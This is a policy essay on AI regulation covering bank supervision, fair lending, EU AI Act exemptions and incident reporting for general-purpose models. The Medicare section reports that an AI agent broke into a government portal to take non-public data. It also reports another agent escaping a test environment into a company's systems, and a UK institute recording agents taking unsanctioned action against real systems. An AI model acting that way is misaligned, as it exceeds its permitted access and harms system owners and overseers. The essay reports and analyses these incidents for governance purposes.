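The OCC's supervisory framework for banks' use of super intelligence has 16 components, including testing, human oversight and vendor risk. The main idea is that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rule-following agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). But the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues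 Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) concludes that it creates no new expectations for banks, though it shows them what examiners might ask.

State supervisors may fill part of the gap for smaller banks. In September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Banks can also use the financial version of the NIST framework.

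Examiners' powers to act on their findings are also changing. In August the OCC and FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices in which examiners tell a bank to fix something. The OCC (2026) said it aimed to focus on the most significant risks. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

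### A harm that no single file shows

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for a loan. The bank approves 600 from group A and 420 from group B, so the approval ratio is 420/600, or 0.70. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. If the bank had approved group B at the same rate as group A, it would have approved 180 more people, but nobody can say which 180, because every refused applicant in either group may have a short credit history or high debts.

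The ratio alone doesn't show why the gap exists. The table gives two invented banks with the same totals and divides their applicants by credit score.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Bank 1, higher scores | 525 of 700 (75%) | 255 of 340 (75%) |
| Bank 1, lower scores | 75 of 300 (25%) | 165 of 660 (25%) |
| Bank 2, higher scores | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Bank 2, lower scores | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |
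| Total at either bank | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

At Bank 2, group B does worse even among people with similar scores, so another factor in the model must be responsible. That factor might be legitimate, such as income, or it might resemble the school default rate that Massachusetts objected to at Earnest.

Bank 1 treats people with similar scores alike, and its gap comes entirely from differences in their scores. Whether that is fair depends on how well the scores predict repayment in each group, and on whether another measure would predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap.

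Ordinary model risk management could miss the problem at both banks. Outcomes analysis compares predicted defaults with actual ones, and a model can predict defaults accurately among borrowers even when the approval ratio is 0.70. The sections of SR 26-2 on validation and monitoring don't include a comparison between groups. Examiners who check compliance with lending law can make that comparison, but they need to know who belongs to which group.

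The ratio is also harder to interpret for small lenders. If a lender had 50 applicants in each group and approved 30 from one and 21 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.70, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

### Testing without the applicants' ethnicity

US lenders often don't have the data for this comparison. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants for their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, sets out some exceptions in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*.

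The ban has a sensible purpose, since a lender that doesn't know an applicant's race can't easily use it. But a model may still pick up race indirectly, through a school or ZIP code, and the lender lacks the data to detect this.

The largest exception is for home loans, where lenders must collect and report ethnicity, race and sex, which makes research possible. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a consumer group's press release, cites a New York Attorney General's report on mortgages, which found that lenders refused applicants of colour more often than White applicants with similar credit scores and incomes.

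Many small-business lenders must collect such data too. But in May 2026 the CFPB dropped the reasons for refusal and the loan's price from the data they must report, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. An analyst could therefore find a gap in approvals but would have less information to explain it.

For credit cards, car loans and student loans like Earnest's, the main option is a "self-test", in which the lender may ask about ethnicity to check its own compliance. It must tell applicants that they don't have to answer, and those who answer may not be typical of all applicants.

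A lender can also estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses, but errors in the estimate hide part of the gap in approval rates. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 420 of 1,000 in group B, a ratio of 0.70. If it assigns 200 typical applicants from each group to the other, it will count 564 approvals for group A and 456 for group B, a ratio of 0.81. The bank would then wrongly pass a test based on the 80% threshold that US agencies use for hiring.

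### Reasons for a refusal

US law gives each refused applicant some protection even if nobody compares groups. Under Regulation B, a lender must send the applicant a written notice that either states the specific reasons or explains how to get them. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the applicant has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The lender must give the principal reasons, and writing that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score isn't enough.

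With a simple points system, the reasons for a credit decision are easy to find. If an applicant lost 40 points for high card balances, 25 for a short credit history and 5 for a recent move, the first two are the principal reasons.

Complex models are harder to explain because their inputs interact. Suppose a model deducts no points for a new job if the applicant's debts are low, and none for high debts if the applicant has held the same job for years, but deducts 60 points for a new job and high debts together. The main reason for the deduction could be the job or the debts, and different explanation methods may divide the 60 points differently.

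The CFPB published two circulars on the reasons lenders must give for credit decisions. In the later one, CFPB (2023), the agency said that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from its sample checklist if those weren't the real reasons. The CFPB withdrew the earlier circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one as withdrawn too. The regulation itself still requires specific reasons, but lenders have less official advice on how to give them when they use a complex model.

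Reasons for refusal let applicants correct errors, such as a wrong income, and examiners can check them against the model. They don't reveal unequal treatment by themselves. In the example, all 580 people refused in group B could receive accurate letters without learning that the bank approved far more people in group A. If a lender knew the applicants' ethnicity, though, it could count how often it gave each reason to each group. If one reason appeared in 300 letters to group B and 60 to group A, the lender could start by examining the variable behind it.

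### Unequal effect under US law

For decades, a lender could break Regulation B without meaning to discriminate. Under the "effects test", also called disparate impact, a practice could be illegal if it hurt one group more than others and the lender couldn't justify it. The test suits algorithms well because a model has no intentions to prove, and its builders may not have known about the effect.

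The CFPB removed the test in a rule it published on 22 April 2026, five days after SR 26-2. It holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July.

Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two firms that test lending models for bias sued in Washington in May. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case, in Massachusetts, on 29 October.

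The outcome is uncertain. The plaintiffs argue that the statute permits disparate-impact claims and that an agency can't remove them. Consumer Finance Monitor expects an appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB, because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. In 2015 the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a different law, the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans.

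States can also act against unequal effects under their own laws, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with Earnest. A change to a federal regulation does not by itself repeal those laws. In late 2026, a lender with an approval ratio of 0.70 and no intent to discriminate probably faces little risk from the CFPB, but it could still face action by a state attorney general or, for home loans, a private lawsuit.

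A lender now has less reason to run the comparison. An examiner can still ask for it, but will find it harder to insist that the bank act on a result that breaks no federal rule.

### How the EU AI Act relies on financial rules

The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, but banks in the EU already have to follow detailed rules on internal governance, which cover responsibilities, controls and risk management. The Act lets financial firms subject to those rules meet some of its duties by following them.

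| Duty under the AI Act | What applies to financial firms |
|---|---|
| Quality management by the provider (Article 17) | Following the governance rules is enough, except on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting |
| Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26) | Following the governance rules is enough |
| Keeping technical documents and logs | The firm keeps them with its existing financial records |
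| Monitoring plan after sale (Article 72) | The firm may build it into its existing monitoring if protection is equivalent |
| Enforcement (Article 74) | Normally the national financial supervisor |

The requirements for the AI system itself remain. For example, the provider has to examine its data for possible bias and make the system appropriately accurate. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions about them and of the main elements of those decisions.

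When existing bank supervisors oversee automated credit decisions, banks do not have to keep two sets of records for two authorities. Enforcement also falls to supervisors who already have access to banks, instead of a new body that would have to learn how lending works.

Letting banks meet AI Act duties by following banking governance rules works less well where the two sets of rules have different aims. The banking rules exist largely to keep banks sound, while the AI Act also protects the people whom a decision affects. The exceptions in Article 17 partly deal with this, since a bank that builds its own model can't rely on governance rules alone to manage the risks to applicants. But a bank that buys its model could meet its monitoring duty under Article 26 with checks that focus on its own losses and might never compare approval rates.

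Other sectors could copy the arrangement only if they already have similar supervision. An employer that screens CVs has no supervisor who regularly inspects its hiring software, so no existing oversight could replace the Act's own duties. Medical device regulators know medicine well, but they mostly oversee manufacturers, while the evidence of drift is in hospitals.

A general AI law that counts compliance with a sector's rules as compliance with its own also becomes weaker if the sector relaxes those rules, without any vote to amend it. Such a law would have weakened in the United States when, within a single week, the banking agencies loosened model supervision and the CFPB removed the effects test. Lawmakers could limit that risk by keeping a few duties in the general law whatever the sector does. For lending, the most useful duty would be a regular comparison of approval rates between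 groups.

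## The EU AI Act's exceptions for machinery and medical devices

The EU lets banks meet some of the AI Act's duties by following banking rules. Overlap with existing law was a bigger problem for products, because the EU already had detailed safety laws for lifts, toys, machines and medical devices, and manufacturers were starting to build AI into all of them. The Act's drafters linked it to these laws in two ways. In July 2026, before the high-risk rules had taken effect, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved machinery from one arrangement to the other and nearly moved medical devices too.

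### Section A and Section B

Section A of the Act's Annex I covers lifts, toys, recreational boats and medical devices, and it covered machinery until July 2026. Products in this section are subject to both the Act and their own product law.

In Section B, which covers cars and aircraft, sector law mostly applies alone and the Act has an indirect effect. For example, when the Commission writes AI rules under aviation law, it has to take the Act's requirements into account. Under Recital 27 of the signed amendments, corresponding requirements are expected to be added to the Section B laws "in due course", but the recital sets no deadline.

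Suppose a company sells the same person-detecting software to a lift maker, to stop doors closing on people, and to a carmaker, for emergency braking. The lift maker has to show that the software meets the Act's rules on training data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. The carmaker has to meet similar rules only if vehicle regulators have written their own.

### One scan reader under two laws

Medical devices are the best place to see how much work Section A duplicates. Software that marks possible lung tumours on CT scans usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments have authorised to check products before sale. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to the official FAQ on how device law and the Act fit together, explains that most AI devices needing a notified body are high-risk under the Act. Its manufacturer would face these duties:

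| Duty | Device law | AI Act | Result for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Yes | Yes | One process, with more risks to cover |
| Quality management | Yes | Yes | One system, with added parts |
| Technical documents | Yes | Yes | One file, but longer |
| Check by a notified body | Yes | Yes | One procedure, two sets of requirements |
| Monitoring after sale | Yes | Yes | One system can serve both |
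| Clinical evidence | Yes | No | No change |
| Examining training data for bias | Not specifically | Yes | New work |
| Automatic logs | Not specifically | Yes | New work |
| Design for human oversight | Not specifically | Yes | New work |

Incident reporting mostly stays under device law. In the first five rows both laws impose a duty, but Article 8 of the EU AI Act lets the manufacturer put the Act's tests and paperwork into the documents and procedures that product law already requires. For example, device law already requires the manufacturer to work out, in its risk file, what happens if the software misses a tumour. The Act also requires it to consider fundamental rights, so it would have to check whether the software misses more tumours in one ethnic group.

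The last three rows are mostly additions. Suppose 19,000 of the 20,000 scans in the training set came from new scanners at large hospitals. A clinical study might show that the software does worse on older scanners, but only if the study included some. The Act requires the manufacturer to check the training data for such gaps, whatever the study found.

The overlap can still delay products. A notified body has to check both sets of requirements in one procedure, and a dispute over either could hold up the product. Notified bodies that work under Section A laws also have to apply for a separate designation under the Act by late January 2028. If few apply, manufacturers may have to wait.

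### How late standards changed the timetable

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, on 2 August 2026, and to Annex I products a year later. Companies were supposed to have European standards to work from by then, but CEN and CENELEC missed both of their 2025 deadlines for writing them. In the recitals to the amending regulation, lawmakers said the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

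Without a standard, a company has to defend its own reading of the Act, and some manufacturers would also lose the option of assessing their own products. Certain product laws let a manufacturer do this, without a notified body, if it follows harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, Article 43 allows it only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications issued by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If any of those requirements isn't covered, the manufacturer has to hire a notified body.

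In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start date to the standards. According to Cuatrecasas, the rules would have applied at most six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, both rejected this in favour of fixed dates:

| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
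|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as lending and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties will now start even if the standards are late again. Another delay is possible, because only one standard had come out by October 2026, and the European logging standard isn't due until about six months before the first new date.

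Lawmakers also told the Commission to request joint standards, each covering both the Act and a product law. These are to build on the general AI standards, so work on them can't get far until the general ones exist. The joint standards seem unlikely to be ready for every Annex I product by August 2028.

Negotiators had hoped to finish the amendments in April 2026, but a disagreement over Annex I delayed them, according to an article on Mondaq. They reached a deal in May, and the European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments took effect on 27 July, only six days before the original rules for Annex III uses would have started.

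### What else the Omnibus changed

For most high-risk systems, the Omnibus changed the compliance date more than the duties. The date matters because the Act mostly exempts systems that were already on sale before it. Under the amendments, a company that sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were on sale before the deadline.

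This exemption depends on the software staying the same, but an unchanged model can become less accurate through drift. A scan reader first sold in July 2028 could lose accuracy for years as hospitals replaced their scanners, and the high-risk rules would not protect its private buyers. Retraining the model to fix the problem might count as a significant change, which would make all the high-risk duties apply at once. Some companies may therefore delay an update that patients need.

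The Omnibus also lets the Commission relax the Act where the law covering a product protects people at least as well, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. The Council's announcement described these measures as implementing acts, but under the published law they are delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block.

For the scan reader, the Commission might decide that device law's risk management is good enough for physical harm. It would have a harder time dropping the examination of training data, since device law has no specific equivalent. The test suits disputes about overlap because the Commission applies it to one requirement at a time and considers whether an existing rule already does the same job.

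### Machinery's move to Section B

Lawmakers moved the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation to Section B without waiting for that comparison, so the Act's requirements don't apply to it directly. The recitals cite possible overlaps between the two laws, the specific nature of the machinery sector and the need to simplify. Parliament summed up the aim as "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety". The change wasn't in the Commission's original proposal. Cuatrecasas traces it to the negotiating positions that the Council and Parliament adopted in March 2026. Parliament's position would have moved every Section A law.

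Machinery is subject to a stricter version of Section B than aviation. The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, training data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The requirements must also cover the manufacturer's quality management, log storage, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that its system meets machinery law's AI requirements.

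If the Commission acts on time, a machine maker will probably face much the same duties as a lift maker from the same day, but under a different law.

### The trade unions' forklift

Trade unions doubt that the transfer will be complete or on time. Ståhl and Romani (2026) make this case for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, using an invented example set in a warehouse. A forklift has an AI system that is supposed to detect people and brake. A worker steps out from behind some boxes and the system doesn't react, so the driver brakes by hand and stops metres short of a collision. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault, because the system gave no warning and kept no record.

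The example is well chosen because the Act's requirements apply to each part of it. The manufacturer would have to check that the training data suited the setting, and for a warehouse that data should include people half hidden by boxes. It would also have to build in logging that could show whether the camera image was bad or the model misread a good one. An incident form wouldn't have helped, since nobody was hurt and the Act's reporting duty covers only actual harm.

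Ståhl and Romani argue that machinery law has no equivalent duties today, and that lawmakers have replaced clear rules with a promise. They accept that manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but point out that a standard only explains how to meet a legal requirement and can't create one. They want the Commission to publish a timetable with milestones and show how it will carry over each safeguard.

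From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require an outside check of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It also has rules on recording their safety decisions. But it is debatable whether this covers a braking model that stops learning before sale, and the regulation has nothing as detailed as the AI Act's rules on training data.

The gap until 2028 is also smaller than it sounds. The Act's high-risk duties were not due to apply to forklifts until August 2027, and the new law delays them by a year for lifts and medical devices too. But machinery has lost a fallback. If the Commission is late with the new machinery rules, lift makers will still have to meet the Act's duties in August 2028, while forklift makers will have only the older machinery rules to follow. The unions have some reason to worry, because the Commission was late with its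 draft guidance on AI incidents.

Another gap could outlast 2028. The rules that the Commission must carry over are all duties on the manufacturer. They leave out Article 26, which requires users to monitor high-risk systems and keep their logs, and which no longer applies to machinery. A warehouse could own forklifts that log every braking decision and have no duty under the AI Act to keep those logs, so the record that Ståhl and Romani want might be gone a month after the near miss.

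Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exempt AI-supported braking from the rules. The Omnibus did narrow the definition, excluding systems used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. Emergency braking should still count because its purpose is to prevent injuries. So should any system whose failure would endanger people, whatever the manufacturer calls it. Narrowing the definition further could change this.

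### The fight over medical devices

Medical device makers wanted the same treatment as machinery. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the trade association MedTech Europe, supports Parliament's plan to move AI requirements into device law. It argues that manufacturers would gain legal certainty and notified bodies clear criteria, while patients would still get tools checked against robust requirements throughout the product's life. In a newsletter, MedTech Europe describes the benefit as a single, streamlined route to compliance, and attributes the final outcome to the Council, which insisted on keeping both laws.

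*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), an appeal to Parliament before the vote by the health campaign group Health Action International, argues instead that under Parliament's plan AI medical devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give it meaning. The group didn't think copying the Act's requirements into device law would close the gap.

Both sides were arguing about a plan whose details nobody had seen. An observer quoted by Medical Device Network liked the idea of one set of rules but saw no clear date for it and expected a "disorderly transition" first.

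The question isn't settled, because the Commission has made two conflicting proposals. The Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, kept the Act as a law for all sectors. A month later, in a revision of device law led by its health department, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, devices would no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add some later. The law firm Taylor Wessing expected the overlap to be settled mainly through this revision.

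The Commission must write AI requirements for machinery by a fixed date. As the Petrie-Flom Center describes the medical device proposal, the Commission could write such requirements for devices but would not have to. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* interprets the proposal the same way, with none of the high-risk requirements applying to devices unless a later act explicitly brought them in. Someone who is not worried about the machinery change could reasonably oppose the device proposal.

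### Misfit, cost, delay or lobbying?

The amendments contain little evidence that lawmakers took machinery out because general AI rules don't work in particular sectors. If the Act's requirements had been wrong for machines, lawmakers would hardly have ordered the Commission to build them into machinery law, or let manufacturers rely on the same standards in the meantime. In recital 37 they describe the requirements as a complement to product law, aimed at risks specific to AI such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

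There is also no evidence that the requirements did fit. No manufacturer had yet been obliged to meet them, so neither side could point to a machine they had made safer or a good product they had kept off the market. The requirements are also so general that a poor fit would be unlikely. For example, they set no figure for accuracy.

Late standards are the best-documented cause of the new dates, since lawmakers cited them and the missed deadlines are on record. But they don't explain why machinery moved to Section B. A delay would have dealt with the late standards, and moving machinery gave the Commission another set of rules to write by 2028.

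Cost explains the move better, though not as well as industry suggests. Companies under Section A must satisfy two laws, but the original Act already let them combine much of the work. The heavier burden that lawmakers describe at the start of the amendments comes from missing standards and authorities, not from the requirements themselves.

Ståhl and Romani attribute the machinery change to sustained lobbying by parts of the industry. They are a party to the dispute, and lobbying can't be the whole explanation, because device makers pressed for the same change and didn't get it. Still, the different treatment of machinery and devices is hard to explain on technical grounds. Device law already provides for clinical evidence, notified bodies and monitoring after sale, so devices had at least as strong a claim to be covered elsewhere. The outcome looks like a political bargain between a Parliament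 that wanted to move everything and a Council that would move only machinery.

The machinery rules due by August 2028 will be better evidence than the amendments of how much the move has changed. If the Commission copies the Act's requirements almost word for word, little will have changed except which law contains them. If it instead writes requirements that only make sense for machines, such as how often a forklift may fail to detect a person half hidden behind a shelf, machinery will have its own standard.

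## General-purpose AI used across sectors

Everyone agrees that a forklift is a machine, so EU lawmakers could argue over which law should cover its brakes. A large language model doesn't belong to one field in that way. A clinic can use it to summarise patients' notes while a bank uses the same model to read loan applications and a teenager talks to it at home. The clinic and the bank have regulators who know their business, but the teenager's conversation has no such regulator.

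Faults also spread differently in general-purpose AI, because every product built on a model inherits the capabilities it gained in training, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. If a new version becomes too ready to agree with its users, it might fail to warn a doctor who types a dose ten times too high, or a loan officer who enters a yearly salary as a monthly one. A medical regulator might hear of the dosing error and a bank examiner might find the bad loan, but neither would have much reason to suspect a common cause. If the same version agrees with a man at home who wrongly believes his neighbours are spying on him, probably no regulator will hear of it.

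### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent turned to the Medicare site after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

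The news spread slowly. This timeline's account of the contacts with the signals agency and OpenAI comes from Guardian reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
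| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and tell Australia's signals intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI documented the breach 54 days after it happened and took another 29 days to email Services Australia, a total delay of 83 days. The company found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, after another of its agents had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an Australian law firm's article, describes the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI apologised to Australia in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It has said it wanted to finish investigating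 before contacting the agency, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay.

OpenAI appears to have written without any AI-specific reporting duty. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, required officials to examine whether Australia's reporting obligations, thresholds and pathways were good enough. They made 18 recommendations, the third of which was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 on 10 November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out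 that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

On the same day, Albanese announced a regulator for companies that build the most advanced models. These companies would have to allow independent evaluation and quickly notify the government of incidents, or face significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They would also have to assess risks and keep publishing their safety frameworks, White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

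A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to report the incident after noticing it, but not the 54 days before it noticed. To shorten those, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents' runs as they happened. A deadline also wouldn't have shortened the nine days the message took to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. For that, the government needed an office that expected such messages. No sector regulator was an obvious choice to receive them, because the agent wasn't a medical device, no patient is known to have come to harm, and the victim was Services Australia.

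### The chatbot lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. It says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet settled whether the allegations are true.

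A chatbot company has no federal reporting duty comparable to a carmaker's duty to report crashes. The FDA's rule on device reports probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a medical device, even though people ask it medical questions. No one licenses or inspects conversations at home. Attorneys general can step in because consumer protection law covers every trade. They can generally demand a company's records while they investigate, but they normally start only after people have been harmed.

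These lawsuits also depend partly on what OpenAI told its customers. A state could win by showing that the company overstated its product's safety, and still not know how often the chatbot does harm or whether an update made it worse. OpenAI has the conversations needed to estimate both. It estimates that over 500,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed, since people in distress may be more likely to use a chatbot. Estimating the harm would require a comparison, for example between users before and after an update, and no authority routinely receives the data to make one.

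### Can sector regulators manage alone?

The UK and the US have largely relied on existing regulators. Examples from banking and road safety give this approach some support. Examiners can inspect any credit model a bank uses, and NHTSA could demand Tesla's internal documents because it already had authority over carmakers.

If the approach works, federal attention should roughly match the level of danger. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. It covers 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposed and enacted laws. A language model had classified each document by which of 14 sectors and 24 risks it covered, and in how much detail. The paper compares these results with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 to 5.

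| Sector | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 (61%) | 282 |
| Other public administration | 392 (57%) | 269 |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 (25%) | 67 |
| Finance and insurance | 93 (14%) | 36 |

The experts' median rating for finance was 5, or "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. Yet only 20% of the documents that deal with fraud and scams mention finance. Hung and colleagues measured this mismatch by converting each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracting the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. A rating of 5 becomes 1, so the gap for fraud in finance would be 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. They then combined the gaps for all 24 risks into one score per sector. Finance had the widest gap. When they also counted how detailed the documents were, finance and health care had the two widest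 gaps.

Hung and colleagues warn that this measures attention, not whether the rules are adequate. Their collection leaves out most laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, and finance and health care have many such laws. A collection like this would tend to miss rules like the 2011 guidance on bank models, which examiners applied to AI for years. The study also gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. A gap of zero isn't a sensible target, because every document about fraud would have to mention finance. Someone who trusts sector regulators could even read the result as good news, since banks have so many other rules that they may need few AI documents.

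That defence is weaker for general-purpose models, because the banking agencies left generative AI out of the guidance that replaced the 2011 version. The study's risk category closest to the chatbot lawsuits, "overreliance and unsafe use", appears in only 82 of the 684 documents, and 24 of those 82 cover it in detail. The 14 sectors do not include private life at home.

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models and so have to govern models built elsewhere. They recorded each jurisdiction's provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions recorded were in binding law. About four in five of the responsible authorities had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Incident-reporting duties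 mostly came from earlier laws and fell on the organisations those laws already covered, such as banks and online platforms. Apart from the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

The mapping is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, so it predates Australia's plans, and it counts provisions without measuring whether they work. But it shows that when governments extend sector rules to these models, the duties apply to the hospital or bank that uses the model and usually not to the company that built it.

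Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, holds that smaller powers can't realistically constrain the leading developers and should concentrate on how people use AI in their own countries. This is a serious argument for a country with no leverage over an American company. But focusing on domestic use doesn't help with the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was still training and testing the agent and nobody in Australia was using it.

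Britain relies on sector regulators, but it also has a central AI Security Institute that tests models. In July 2026 the institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A medical or banking regulator would have had no reason to run those tests. The institute can publish its findings, but because it isn't a regulator, it can't order a developer to change a model. Schwab and colleagues found the same limit in almost all the evaluation bodies they mapped.

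### What model developers must report in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty applies whether a hospital, a bank or a teenager was using the model. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the duty falls on a small number of companies. Sellers of high-risk systems report to national authorities instead, under Article 73.

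It is less clear what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition lists outcomes, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights, and refers to AI systems, meaning finished products. A developer whose model runs inside hundreds of other companies' products has to work out whether a harm came from the model, the other company's software or the user. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) calls the definition somewhat ambiguous and notes that it covers both safety and rights, while most existing reporting schemes handle only one.

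The Medicare breach probably wouldn't meet the definition, because nobody is known to have suffered any of the listed harms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance, partly fills this gap by giving companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from when OpenAI documented the Medicare breach, the deadline would have been 17 August, more than three weeks before the company's email. But the EU rules might not have applied, because the victim was outside the EU and the model wasn't public.

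California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a different threshold and different terms. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires reports of "critical safety incidents", a category with no direct equivalent in the AI Act. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the two laws that found several gaps:

- no way to add up related incidents that are too small to report individually
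- no duty to report near misses
- no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

The lack of a way to add up small incidents matters most for chatbots. A thousand conversations may each make a delusion slightly worse without any one of them being a reportable event. But a definition of a reportable event broad enough to include them could bring the AI Office more reports than it can handle.

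### Seven design choices and nine industries

Wei and Heim list seven choices that anyone designing a reporting scheme has to make, and look at how nine US industries have made them: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They don't propose a finished scheme. The last column applies their list to OpenAI's email of 10 September.

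| Choice | Options | OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | Not settled |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, companies, employees, outside experts, governments | Developer to the owner of the website |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Security |
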